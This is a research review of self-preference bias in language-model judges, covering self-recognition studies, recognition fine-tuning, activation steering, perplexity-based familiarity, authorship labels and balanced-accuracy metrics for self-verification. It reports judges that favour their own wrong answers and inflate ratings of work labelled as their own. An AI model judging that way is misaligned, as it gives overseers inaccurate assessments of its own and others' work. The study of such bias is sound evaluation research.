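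The control training raises a more serious problem. Panickssery and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning procedure itself didn't create the relationship between recognition and preference, because the control models fall on the same line. But on CNN/DailyMail, the copy trained on length scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference, and the copy trained on vowel count, which is nearly the same task, scored about the same. The most likely explanation is that both copies kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was. If GPT-3.5's own summaries were usually the shorter ones, this habit alone would produce both low scores, without either copy having learned anything about who wrote which summary.

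The recognition and preference questions have almost the same layout, so the copy trained to pick its own summary in the recognition question may have kept picking it in the preference question.

The results for individual pairs fit this explanation. Before training, the correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence on the two questions (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.41 on XSum and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail. After training on 500 XSum examples, it rose to 0.74 and 0.82, respectively. The two sets of answers became much more alike, although the paper says that the correlation did not change meaningfully as recognition improved.

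Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that if a model uses length to recognize its own text, length is part of the recognition process and not a rival explanation. This is fair, but it does not explain a recognition score of 0.17. A model with that score separates its own summaries from the others as well as a model at 0.83 does, but misidentifies which are its own.

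They also tested for reverse causation. Training might have made a model write better summaries, which it could then recognize and prefer because of their quality. They had judges compare summaries from before and after fine-tuning, leaving out models whose writing had broken down. The judges gave the newer summaries an average score of 0.46, slightly preferring the older ones. This rules out better writing as the explanation, but a model might still identify a summary as its own because it likes it.

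Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence. They write that correlation alone doesn't prove the hypothesis and that a proper test would need tools for examining a model's internal workings.

### Swapping the labels

In another experiment, which involved no training, Panickssery and colleagues followed each summary with a label naming its source, then swapped the labels. On XSum, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. With the labels swapped, both models preferred the other summary, which was labelled as theirs.

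On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.89, when the labels attributed them to someone else, so something in the text influenced it more than the stated author did. Llama 2's scores were nearly the same with either set of labels.

A label states who wrote the text, so the judge doesn't need to recognize its own writing. The XSum result therefore supports only half of the causal claim, that a belief about authorship can change a preference. It can't show that a judge forms such a belief without a label. The next section covers later studies that test stated authorship more thoroughly.

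### How well newer models recognize their own text

If current models can't recognize their own text, recognition can't explain their self-preference. Studies since 2024 disagree about whether they can.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) adapts the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, wrote questions whose answers should reveal whether another copy of the same model had replied. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer.

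Some models identified their own answers over 90% of the time on particular questions, but none did so consistently. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers as their own. For example, Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 picked Opus's answer 70% of the time. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. The researchers conclude that the models were picking the answer they considered best.

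High accuracy often came from obvious habits. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user, and it picked its own answer 80% of the time with such an opening and 67% without one. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 82% and 62%. Both models stayed above 50% without these clues, so the habits explain only part of their accuracy.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported still worse results for ten newer models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten then read every text and answered whether they had written it. They also tried to name the author from a list of the ten models.

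Each model had written a tenth of the texts it judged, so it could reach 90% accuracy by always saying that a text wasn't its own. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When naming the author, they were right 10–11% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts.

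A model can score below 90% accuracy and still have some ability to recognize its own text. For example, a model that says yes to 60% of its own texts and 10% of other models' texts clearly tells them apart, yet its accuracy is only 87%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is better evidence. This hypothetical model would have an F1 of 0.48, while all ten real models scored below 0.30.

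### Why the results differ

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tests up to 21 models with different questions and kinds of text to explain the conflict. The 250 prompts covered summaries, open conversation, safety questions and programming. The models recognized their own text better when they saw two texts side by side than when they saw one at a time, probably because they could compare the styles. They also did better when the texts appeared in the user's message than as the model's own earlier replies. Accuracy varied a lot between the kinds of text, and a model that did well on one kind could do poorly on another.

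A model's tendency to answer yes or no affects the results only when it is shown a single text and asked whether it wrote it. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one case it reasoned that claiming authorship without being certain was a bad idea. Its reluctance may partly reflect caution, so its answers could understate how well it can recognize its own text. GLM-4.5, which sometimes identified itself as Claude, claimed nearly half of all the texts. St. Amand and colleagues told the models that half of the texts were their own. They gave equal weight to accuracy on each half, so a model that always gave the same answer scored 0.50.

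The result also depends on whose text the model's own is compared with. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that this small chat model could tell its own text from human text in all four of their datasets, and from other models' text in three. But it was using length as a clue. Once all texts were trimmed to the same length, it could still tell its own text from human text but could barely tell it from other chat models' text. A test against human writing may therefore measure whether a model can recognize AI writing in general.

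Language models seem to have quickly become better at spotting AI-written text. In a small test on 100 examples, the blogger n8programs found in *AI Has an Eye for AI* that the accuracy of GPT and Claude models rose from roughly 60–70% in mid-2025 to over 90% by early 2026. Self-preference studies usually compare a judge's outputs with those of other models, so this skill would not help the judge much to tell which text is its own.

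Longer texts did not help models recognize their own writing in the study by Bai and colleagues, although they should provide more clues. The lowest accuracy on the 500-word texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% that a model would get by answering yes every time. Gemini was the only model that mostly answered yes to these texts, so the extra length probably made it more likely to claim authorship without making it better at recognition.

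Models did better on a different task in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues. One model edited part of a story, and the model that wrote the story had to find the edit. Six frontier models did this more accurately than chance, though their accuracy depended heavily on which model had made the edit. The rest of the story gave them a sample of their own style to compare with the edit, whereas a judge reading two complete answers has no such sample.

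### Claiming a text because it is good

Davidson and colleagues' finding that models pick the best answer as their own has held up with newer models. St. Amand and colleagues compared recognition accuracy with Elo ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between models' answers. When the user's message contained two texts, a judge's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which it outranked its rival. Against much stronger rivals, accuracy fell below chance because the judge picked the rival's text as its own.

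The researchers also asked the models which text was better. In the paired tests, differences in preference accounted for 61–89% of the variation in recognition accuracy, depending on the kind of text. This relationship could exist because models prefer text they recognize as their own, or because they claim to have written whichever text they prefer.

Differences in quality did not fully explain the judges' accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each judge would be against a rival with the same Elo rating. In the paired test with texts in the user's message, 21 of 23 judges were above chance, 17 of them clearly. The 23 judges include some models twice, with and without extended reasoning. The evidence was much weaker for single texts presented as the model's earlier replies, where every estimate was within 5 points of chance.

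This is decent evidence that many current models can recognize their own text to some extent. But an equal Elo rating only means that people like two models about equally overall. Suppose a judge prefers its own style for some reason unrelated to recognition, and says it wrote whichever text it prefers. It would pick its own text more than half the time against an equally rated rival, and self-preference would be causing the measured recognition.

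The same problem affects Mahbub and Feng's result. They found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference in comparisons where the judge's own answer was wrong. Actual quality can't explain the correlation, since the other answer was better. But a judge that still believes its wrong answer may both prefer that answer and identify it as its own.

A model can prefer its own text without recognizing it, so Bai and colleagues are mistaken to reason that self-preference requires self-recognition. They also reason that recognition can't be the main cause of self-preference, because their models failed to recognize their own text. This is plausible but not certain. A judge may be influenced by signs of its own authorship that it can't report, or won't report because training has taught it to be cautious about such claims.

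### Training a model to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues improved on the 2024 fine-tuning experiment by training some models to identify another model's text as their own. They trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to do this with text by Qwen 3.0 30B, and Qwen to do it with text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B. They also trained GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B to recognize their own text. The models then ranked answers by several models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval.

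After training to recognize its own text, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. These figures are for training on pairs of conversational texts, which had the largest effect. After learning to claim Qwen's text as its own, GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.33 places higher after the equivalent training. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of recognition training.

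Ranking several answers is different from choosing between "1" and "2", so a habit of answering in a certain format is less likely to explain these results. St. Amand and colleagues argue that the shift towards the claimed text shows that the model's preference depends on which text it believes it wrote, not just on a better ability to distinguish styles. However, the training also rewarded the model for selecting one style, and it may have learned to favour that style whether or not it believed it was the author. A better control would train GPT-OSS to select Qwen's text in answer to a neutral question, such as which text came from "author B". If Qwen's answers rose just as far in the ranking, the belief about authorship would not be needed to explain the change.

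Recognition training can also affect behaviour that has little to do with authorship. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* presents it as a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful output tends to behave badly in unrelated tasks. Recognition training therefore can't be relied on to alter recognition alone.

The fine-tuning studies therefore make it likely that learning to claim a text as their own can increase at least some models' preference for it. They don't show how much of an ordinary judge's self-preference comes from recognition, because ordinary judges have not had this training.

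### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can change a model's internal state directly instead of retraining it, as Ackerman and Panickssery did with Llama3-8b-Instruct. They first compared this chat model with its base model, the version before post-training, on a self-recognition test that showed one text at a time. The chat model scored 52–66% on the four datasets, and the result was statistically significant on three. The base model scored 48–50%. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned what its own writing is like during post-training.

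They then looked for a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The procedure was as follows:

1. Collect 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, in which the model had correctly identified the author of both.
2. Record the activations for each text and average them separately for the model's texts and the human texts.
3. Subtract the human average from the model's average. The difference is a direction in the space of activations.
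4. Remove the parts of this direction related to merely answering "A", "B", "Yes" or "No", or to using words such as "I" and "he".

Adding this direction to the activations as the model answered made it claim to have written nearly every text, including human ones. Subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly every text, including its own. The effects were strongest at layers 14 to 16. In one example, the unaltered model guessed that a journalist had written a news report about election lawsuits, but with the direction added it claimed to have written the report itself.

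Removing the direction altogether reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, which suggests that the model normally uses it. When Ackerman and Panickssery added the direction only to the text being judged, not to the answer, it also changed which texts the model claimed as its own, whether the model saw one text or chose between two. At layer 16, adding the direction had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it does not simply make the model more likely to say yes, though subtracting it had a modest effect on that task.

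It is less clear that the direction represents authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. It may partly represent "writing like a good chat assistant", which would fit the finding that models claim to have written text they think is good. The direction also played only a small role in telling texts apart. When the researchers removed it from the texts themselves, the model became less confident in the correct answer in 53–58% of trials (50% would mean no effect).

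Work on other models also finds internal differences between a model's own text and other text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to tell its news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses in its verdicts. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that five chat models were each less uncertain about the next word when reading their own text than any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. This lower uncertainty may reflect how predictable the text is to the model, which is a different explanation for self-preference than recognition.

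*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another mechanism, in which a model checks whether a text matches what it earlier intended to write. This could work within one conversation, where traces of the intention remain in the model's activations, but a judge that sees its answer in a new conversation has no such traces to check.

Ackerman and Panickssery changed what the model said about authorship but did not measure whether its preferences changed. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) later applied the same kind of steering to self-preference as a possible remedy. Testing whether recognition causes the preference would require altering only the authorship direction and checking whether the judge's excess over matched proxies changes.

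## Testing two other explanations: familiar text and stated authorship

A judge could favour its own answers without recognizing its own writing. It might prefer text that it can easily predict, which usually includes its own. It could also be responding to a statement in the prompt about who wrote an answer, whether or not the statement is true.

### How familiarity could produce self-preference

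A text's perplexity, or how unexpected it is to a model, comes from the probability pᵢ that the model gives each of the N tokens after reading everything before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln pᵢ)

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of 1/4.

Wataoka and colleagues tested whether judges prefer answers with low perplexity. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, in which people compared answers from two models. The procedure was as follows:

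1. Compute each judge's perplexity for both answers, given the user's question.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by the difference between the two perplexities.
3. In each bin, compare how often the judge and the human voters preferred a given answer.
4. Repeat the comparison separately for pairs that include the judge's own answer and pairs that don't.

The human votes are important because predictable text may also be better. For instance, an answer that stays on topic is probably easier to predict than one that wanders.

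Six open models served as judges. Perplexity affected the judgments of four of them (two Vicuna models, Koala-13B and a model from the OpenAssistant project) more strongly than it affected people's. All six assigned their own answers lower perplexity (greater predictability) on average than other models' answers. When the difference in perplexity was similar, the same four judges picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that "the essence of the bias lies in perplexity".

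This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. GPT-4 showed by far the most self-preference in the study, but the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities, so they left it out of this test. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose judgments also depended on perplexity more than people's did. However, none of the answers in the data came from those models, so the test didn't measure how they judge their own text.

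The OpenAssistant model also doesn't fit the theory well. It preferred predictable text, and its own text was more predictable to it, so it should have favoured itself, but its measured bias was slightly negative. Length may also explain part of the pattern, because the later words of a long answer are often easier to predict. A judge that favours long answers would then appear to favour low perplexity, and the analysis doesn't adjust for length.

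One of the paper's examples suggests a different kind of familiarity. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see physical objects. Human voters preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favor answers that follow the policies it learned in training. A judge could do this even if the wording was new to it.

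### Newer evidence on familiarity

*Who Judges Matters* measured familiarity in judges that never saw their own outputs. Across four open model families from 2024, a family's answers won 6.7 percentage points more often on average under a judge from that family than under judges from the other three. Text from a judge's own family was also more familiar to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families.

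When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because something else could make text both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. They also measured perplexity only on the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, this is good evidence that familiarity and family preference are correlated. Self-recognition can't explain this preference unless the judge mistakes text from another model in its family for its own.

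If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear among equally familiar texts. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open judges by sorting outputs into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable group, judges wrongly passed their own failing outputs 1.48 times as often as other models' failing outputs on code (LiveCodeBench), but only 1.03 times as often on medical conversations (HealthBench). So familiarity could account for nearly all of the effect on medical conversations, but apparently not on code. The groups are broad, though, so a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable ones within a group.

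Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges which outputs they had written. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own, and lower for its own outputs that it missed. This seems to support recognition as an explanation for the bias, but a judge that mistakes its failing code for good code may also be more likely to identify that code as its own.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) instead reports that models share a preference for text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Its review of earlier work describes self-preference as small, variable and mostly due to style.

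### How to separate familiarity from recognition

The two explanations make different predictions if researchers change predictability and perceived authorship separately while keeping quality fixed:

| Change to the comparison | Prediction if familiarity is the cause | Prediction if recognition is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the judge's answer with an equally predictable one by another model, which the judge doesn't claim | The preference stays | The preference disappears |
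| Reword the judge's answer so that it is less predictable, but the judge still claims it | The preference falls | The preference stays |

The matched-proxy control could test whether familiar text explains the bias. Researchers would choose proxy answers whose perplexity for the judge is close to that of the judge's own answer. Any excess preference for its own answer that remained would need another explanation.

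The second test is harder because a judge may recognize its own text partly by how predictable the text is. If so, rewording the text would reduce both familiarity and recognition. Researchers therefore need to measure both after every change, and a change that affects only one is the most informative.

### Disguising the judge's answer

Mahbub and Feng tried to weaken recognition by changing a few words. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and wrote a short reason for it. The judge then saw its own answer next to a rival's in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The main results concern harmful cases, where the judge was wrong and the rival was right.

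Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. The rival's answer stayed the same. All five main judges then picked the rival's correct answer more often and recognized their own answers less often. The same happened with four additional judges:

| Judge | Picked the rival's right answer, original | Picked the rival's right answer, two synonyms | Recognized its own answer, original | Recognized its own answer, two synonyms |
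| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

In other words, H fell by only 3 to 7 points, so most of the self-preference survived the disguise.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker recognition, but this table doesn't support that explanation very well. Mistral improved the most, although it almost never recognized its own answer to begin with. Kimi's recognition fell by only about one point.

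The synonyms may simply have made the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers, with five people per pair, and found no difference in quality. A large loss of quality is also unlikely because the alterations changed the judges' verdicts much less when the altered answer was another model's.

The synonym test doesn't rule out familiarity, however. Mahbub and Feng took the idea from methods for detecting AI text, which rely on small edits raising a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. The edits would therefore reduce a judge's familiarity with its own answer more than with other answers, and we would see the same results even if the judge couldn't tell who wrote each one.

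Roytburg and colleagues repeated the QuALITY comparison with matched proxies for three of the judges, using the original answers. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave the proxies. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points less than it gave the proxies, and Llama-3.1-8B gave its own 7.6 points less. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gained more overall accuracy from the synonyms than any other judge Mahbub and Feng tested. It had no excess preference for itself, so the synonyms probably helped by moving its votes towards rivals that were usually better. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five main judges, lost overall accuracy with the synonyms.

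Mahbub and Feng also tested code, where it is easier to change the style without changing what the answer does. A separate model rewrote the judge's programs in a different style, and the researchers kept only rewrites that gave the same output as the original on every test case. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own failing code with working code from GPT-3.5 Turbo, it picked the working code 22.7% of the time before the rewrite and 54.5% after. Its recognition of its own code barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages appear to come from only about 22 programs, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. In comparisons with some other models' code, the rewrite made no difference.

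### Why a full paraphrase can fail

Mahbub and Feng tried to remove every difference in style by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Although a few synonyms may help, the judges' harmful self-preference went up with this change, and they also became more likely to identify their original answer as their own.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to "shared belief". Even when both answers have the same style, the judge can still detect which one agrees with its own interpretation of the passage. Suppose the judge answers that the villain in a story acted out of fear, while the rival correctly answers that he acted out of greed. Rewording the rival's answer won't remove this disagreement unless it also changes the meaning.

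Shared belief is a good explanation for why self-preference remains after paraphrasing, but not for why it rises above its original level. Removing a style that favoured the judge should have lowered it slightly. The rise may have occurred because some judges preferred the rival's original style to their own. The paraphrases may also have been less convincing than the originals, perhaps because a judge restates an answer badly when it disagrees with it. The human quality check covered only the synonyms, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

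The rise in recognition is also hard to interpret. After paraphrasing, both answers are in the judge's own words, so asking which one it wrote is close to asking which one it agrees with.

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether judges favour their own writing when it supports an option they did not choose. They paired the judge's original, wrong option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct option, while the two weaker judges became less likely to pick it. Mahbub and Feng take the stronger judges' result as evidence that stronger models favour their own writing even against their own beliefs. But a stronger model may also write a better argument, and an unbiased judge could switch to the correct option for that reason.

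Rewording an answer so that the judge won't recognize it as its own is a limited test. Small edits change familiarity and recognition together, and large edits may change the quality of the argument. Even a perfect disguise leaves the answer's conclusion unchanged, so a judge that consistently follows its own opinion will keep choosing its own wrong answers.

### Removing the prose altogether

Researchers can have judges evaluate something that contains none of a model's own writing, instead of disguising a text. The story selections in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* meet this condition because all ten models chose from the same ready-made sentences. Each sentence constrains the story by describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model made 30 selections, for a total of 300.

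A simple classifier still correctly identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. So each model tended to make its own distinctive choices, even though it hadn't written any of the sentences.

In the blind test, each model rated all 300 selections three times for originality, coherence, how well the constraints depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' on a seven-point scale, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But most of the other judges also rated both models' selections highly. At the other end, Qwen3.6-35B rated its own selections 0.90 points lower than the others'.

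After adjusting for quality and strictness, the average bonus for a judge's own selections was near zero only when two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, were left out. It was +0.003 points without them (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06) and +0.181 with them. For each of the four qualities, these two judges had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

Judges that give nearly the same score to every selection can bias the estimate of self-preference. Suppose a judge gives every selection a 6, including its own, which the other judges rate at 4. The regression predicts a lower score for such a weak selection, so part of the difference is counted as self-preference even though the judge scored every selection the same.

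Leaving judges out after seeing their ratings can distort the result, so the researchers also kept all ten and allowed the size of the bonus to differ between judges. The average bonus stayed at +0.181, but its confidence interval widened, running from −0.08 to +0.44. This result is less reassuring than the +0.003 because it does not rule out a moderate average bias.

The researchers argue that the blind result counts against the familiarity explanation. Each model has typical choices, so its own selections should be the most familiar to it, but the judges didn't favour their own. I think this argument is weak. They didn't measure perplexity, and all the judges saw the same ready-made sentences in random order. A model may often choose a particular sentence without finding its wording any easier to predict.

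The blind result is better evidence that judges don't generally favour their own choices of story material. It can't rule out that they favour their own prose, because the design leaves that prose out.

### Labels that say "your own" or "another model's"

The 2024 label swap showed that a stated author can change a verdict, but its summaries also carried each model's style. Story selections avoid this problem. The second experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used 40 pairs of selections per judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had rated almost equally in the blind test. The judge then rated every selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

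| Who made the selection | Average score with the label "your own selection" | Average score with the label "another language model" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The effect was largest for originality (+0.53) and for how well the constraints depended on one another (+0.57).

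Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points relative to the blind scores, and the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28. So roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from lower scores for work labeled as another model's. The pattern varied by judge. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 under the "own" label and hardly changed them under the other one. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 under the "another language model" label and did not raise them under the "own" label. Six judges showed both effects.

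Part of the penalty may come from a low opinion of AI work rather than a preference for one's own. The label "another language model" identifies the selection as AI-made, and any judge might mark it down for that. A third label, such as "a selection by a professional editor" or "a selection by participant B", would help separate the two.

The label effect also appeared with ordinary text but was smaller. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a similar style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A judge may therefore apply a different standard to its own work rather than just rate it more generously. Stated authorship also moves code ratings by at most about half a point out of ten (see the next section).

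These results don't explain self-preference in blind tests, where the judge sees no label. They matter most when a developer tells the model in the prompt that it is checking its own earlier work.

### Labels that name a model

A judge named Claude that sees the label "Claude" learns that the text is its own, but it also draws on what it has learned about Claude's reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong the effect of reputation can be. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. They then chose the best post for each title without labels, with correct labels and with two sets of false labels.

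Without labels, each model chose its own posts 45–50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. With correct labels, Claude's figure rose from 46.7% to 60%, while Gemini's fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. The other two judges also chose posts with Claude's name more often and posts with Gemini's name less often, so reputation is a simpler explanation for both changes than a shift in self-preference.

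Saraf and colleagues' figures show that, under the first set of false labels, two judges favoured their own text when it carried another model's name. Claude gave 54% of its votes to posts it had written that were labelled as ChatGPT's, and Gemini gave 51% of its votes to posts it had written that were labelled as Claude's. This conflicts with the paper's claim that, under these labels, the judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own.

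The study used only ten titles and three judges, and it didn't adjust for the quality of the posts. It is decent evidence that a model's name can change a verdict, but it doesn't reliably show how large each name's effect is.

Researchers who have to use real names can compare judges to separate the effect of a name's reputation from the effect of telling a judge that the text is its own. Suppose that putting Claude's name on a text raises the score from other models by 0.5 points and the score from Claude by 0.7. Reputation probably accounts for the first 0.5 points, and Claude's belief that the text is its own could add at most the other 0.2. This assumes that Claude shares the other judges' opinion of its name and that it knows what it is called. GLM-4.5 would be a poor subject because it sometimes identified itself as Claude. An anonymous label like "your own selection" avoids both problems.

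## Measuring self-verification without the bias

A model that approves nearly all of its own answers is a poor checker, but most of its verdicts will be correct if most of its answers are. If most of its answers are wrong, the same behavior gives it a very low score. A test of self-verification can therefore measure how good the answers were instead of how well the model checks them.

### How self-preference changes pairwise accuracy

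In a pairwise test, accuracy is the share of the disagreement set in which the judge picks the right answer. The judge's own answer is right at the rate p, and the judge then picks it at the rate L. The rival's answer is right at the rate 1 − p, and the judge then picks it at the rate 1 − H, leaving ties aside. Together:

accuracy = p·L + (1 − p)·(1 − H)

A judge that always picks its own answer has L = 1 and H = 1, so its accuracy is simply p. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the two kinds of question equal weight, however many there are of each:

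balanced accuracy = (L + 1 − H)/2

| Judge | p | L | H | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model that always picks itself | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% | 50% |
| Weak model that always picks itself | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 50% |
| Judge from the running example | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 75% | 65% |

The first two judges do no checking, and both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin flip. The judge from the running example scores ten points lower on balanced accuracy than on plain accuracy because it judges its answers much more accurately on the 70 questions it got right than on the 30 it got wrong.

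Rearranging the first formula shows when p matters:

accuracy = (1 − H) + p·(L + H − 1)

The term in the last brackets is the fairness measure that Wataoka and colleagues use for self-preference. If it is zero, p has no effect on accuracy, but if it is positive, a judge gains accuracy just by getting more of its own answers right. In the running example it is 0.50, so with the same L and H, the judge would score 55% at p = 0.3 and 80% at p = 0.8.

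Extra bias can improve a strong model's accuracy as a judge of its own answers. Suppose a judge has L = 0.70 and H = 0.40, and a new prompt makes it more likely to accept its own answers, raising L to 0.80 and H to 0.60. Its accuracy rises from 68% to 72% if p is 0.8, but falls from 63% to 52% if p is 0.3. Balanced accuracy falls from 65% to 60% in both cases.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show which way a judge leans, so readers still need L and H separately. A judge with L = 0.40 and H = 0.10 also scores 65%, but it favours other models' answers.

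### Whether better generators are better judges

Chen, Wei and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how well models solve a task and how well they judge it, and concluded that good solvers are also good judges. But they measured judge accuracy on the disagreement set without balancing it, and a stronger model's own answer is correct more often against the same seven rivals (a higher p). Eleven judges that always picked their own answers would also have shown a strong correlation, even if none of them could check an answer.

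The published MATH500 results suggest that this explains part of the correlation. The last column below is 100% minus the harmful rate. It is an upper limit on how often the judge picked the rival's right answer over its own wrong one, because the judge could also declare a tie.

| Judge | Accuracy on the disagreement set | Rival's right answers picked, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 67.3% |
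| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 13.8% |

Qwen2.5-72B had the highest accuracy but also picked its own wrong answers most often. Llama-3.3-70B, however, reached 82% accuracy while picking its own wrong answers only about a third of the time, so some of the correlation probably reflects real skill.

The most extreme case is Qwen2.5-72B against Mistral-7B. Its accuracy was 98.8%, its harmful rate was 100%, and 99.1% of its self-picks were right. All three figures are consistent with a disagreement set of 334 questions in which Qwen was right on 331, picked itself on 330 of those, and picked itself on all 3 of the others. Its balanced accuracy would then be about 50%. Three questions are far too few to show whether Qwen can spot its mistakes, even with an accuracy of 98.8%.

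Chen, Wei and colleagues count ties as wrong, which may also strengthen the correlation. Under this rule, a judge that always votes for the first answer would score 0% instead of 50%. Small models often vote by position, so the rule probably lowers their scores more than those of large models.

Balanced accuracy for all 11 judges would show how much of the correlation remains, but it can't be calculated from the published tables because some rows for small judges conflict. For example, against Mistral-7B on MATH500, all of Qwen2.5-3B's self-picks are listed as right, which contradicts the listed 71.4% rate at which it picked its own answer when that answer was wrong.

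Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that people can place more trust in the verdicts of models that are good at a task, and so may need less human review where checking is expensive. Roytburg and colleagues note that many studies found the same correlation but none separated it from their figures for bias. A simple test would have each judge compare right and wrong answers written by two other models. The judge would have no answer of its own to favour, so its p wouldn't affect the result.

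### Accepting or rejecting single answers

With single answers, the judge, or verifier, accepts or rejects each one. Let a be the share of answers that are right, T the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

accuracy = a·T + (1 − a)·(1 − F)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and accepts 95% of the right ones. The table shows what happens if it accepts more of its wrong answers.

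| | 30% of wrong answers accepted | 60% of wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 67.5% |
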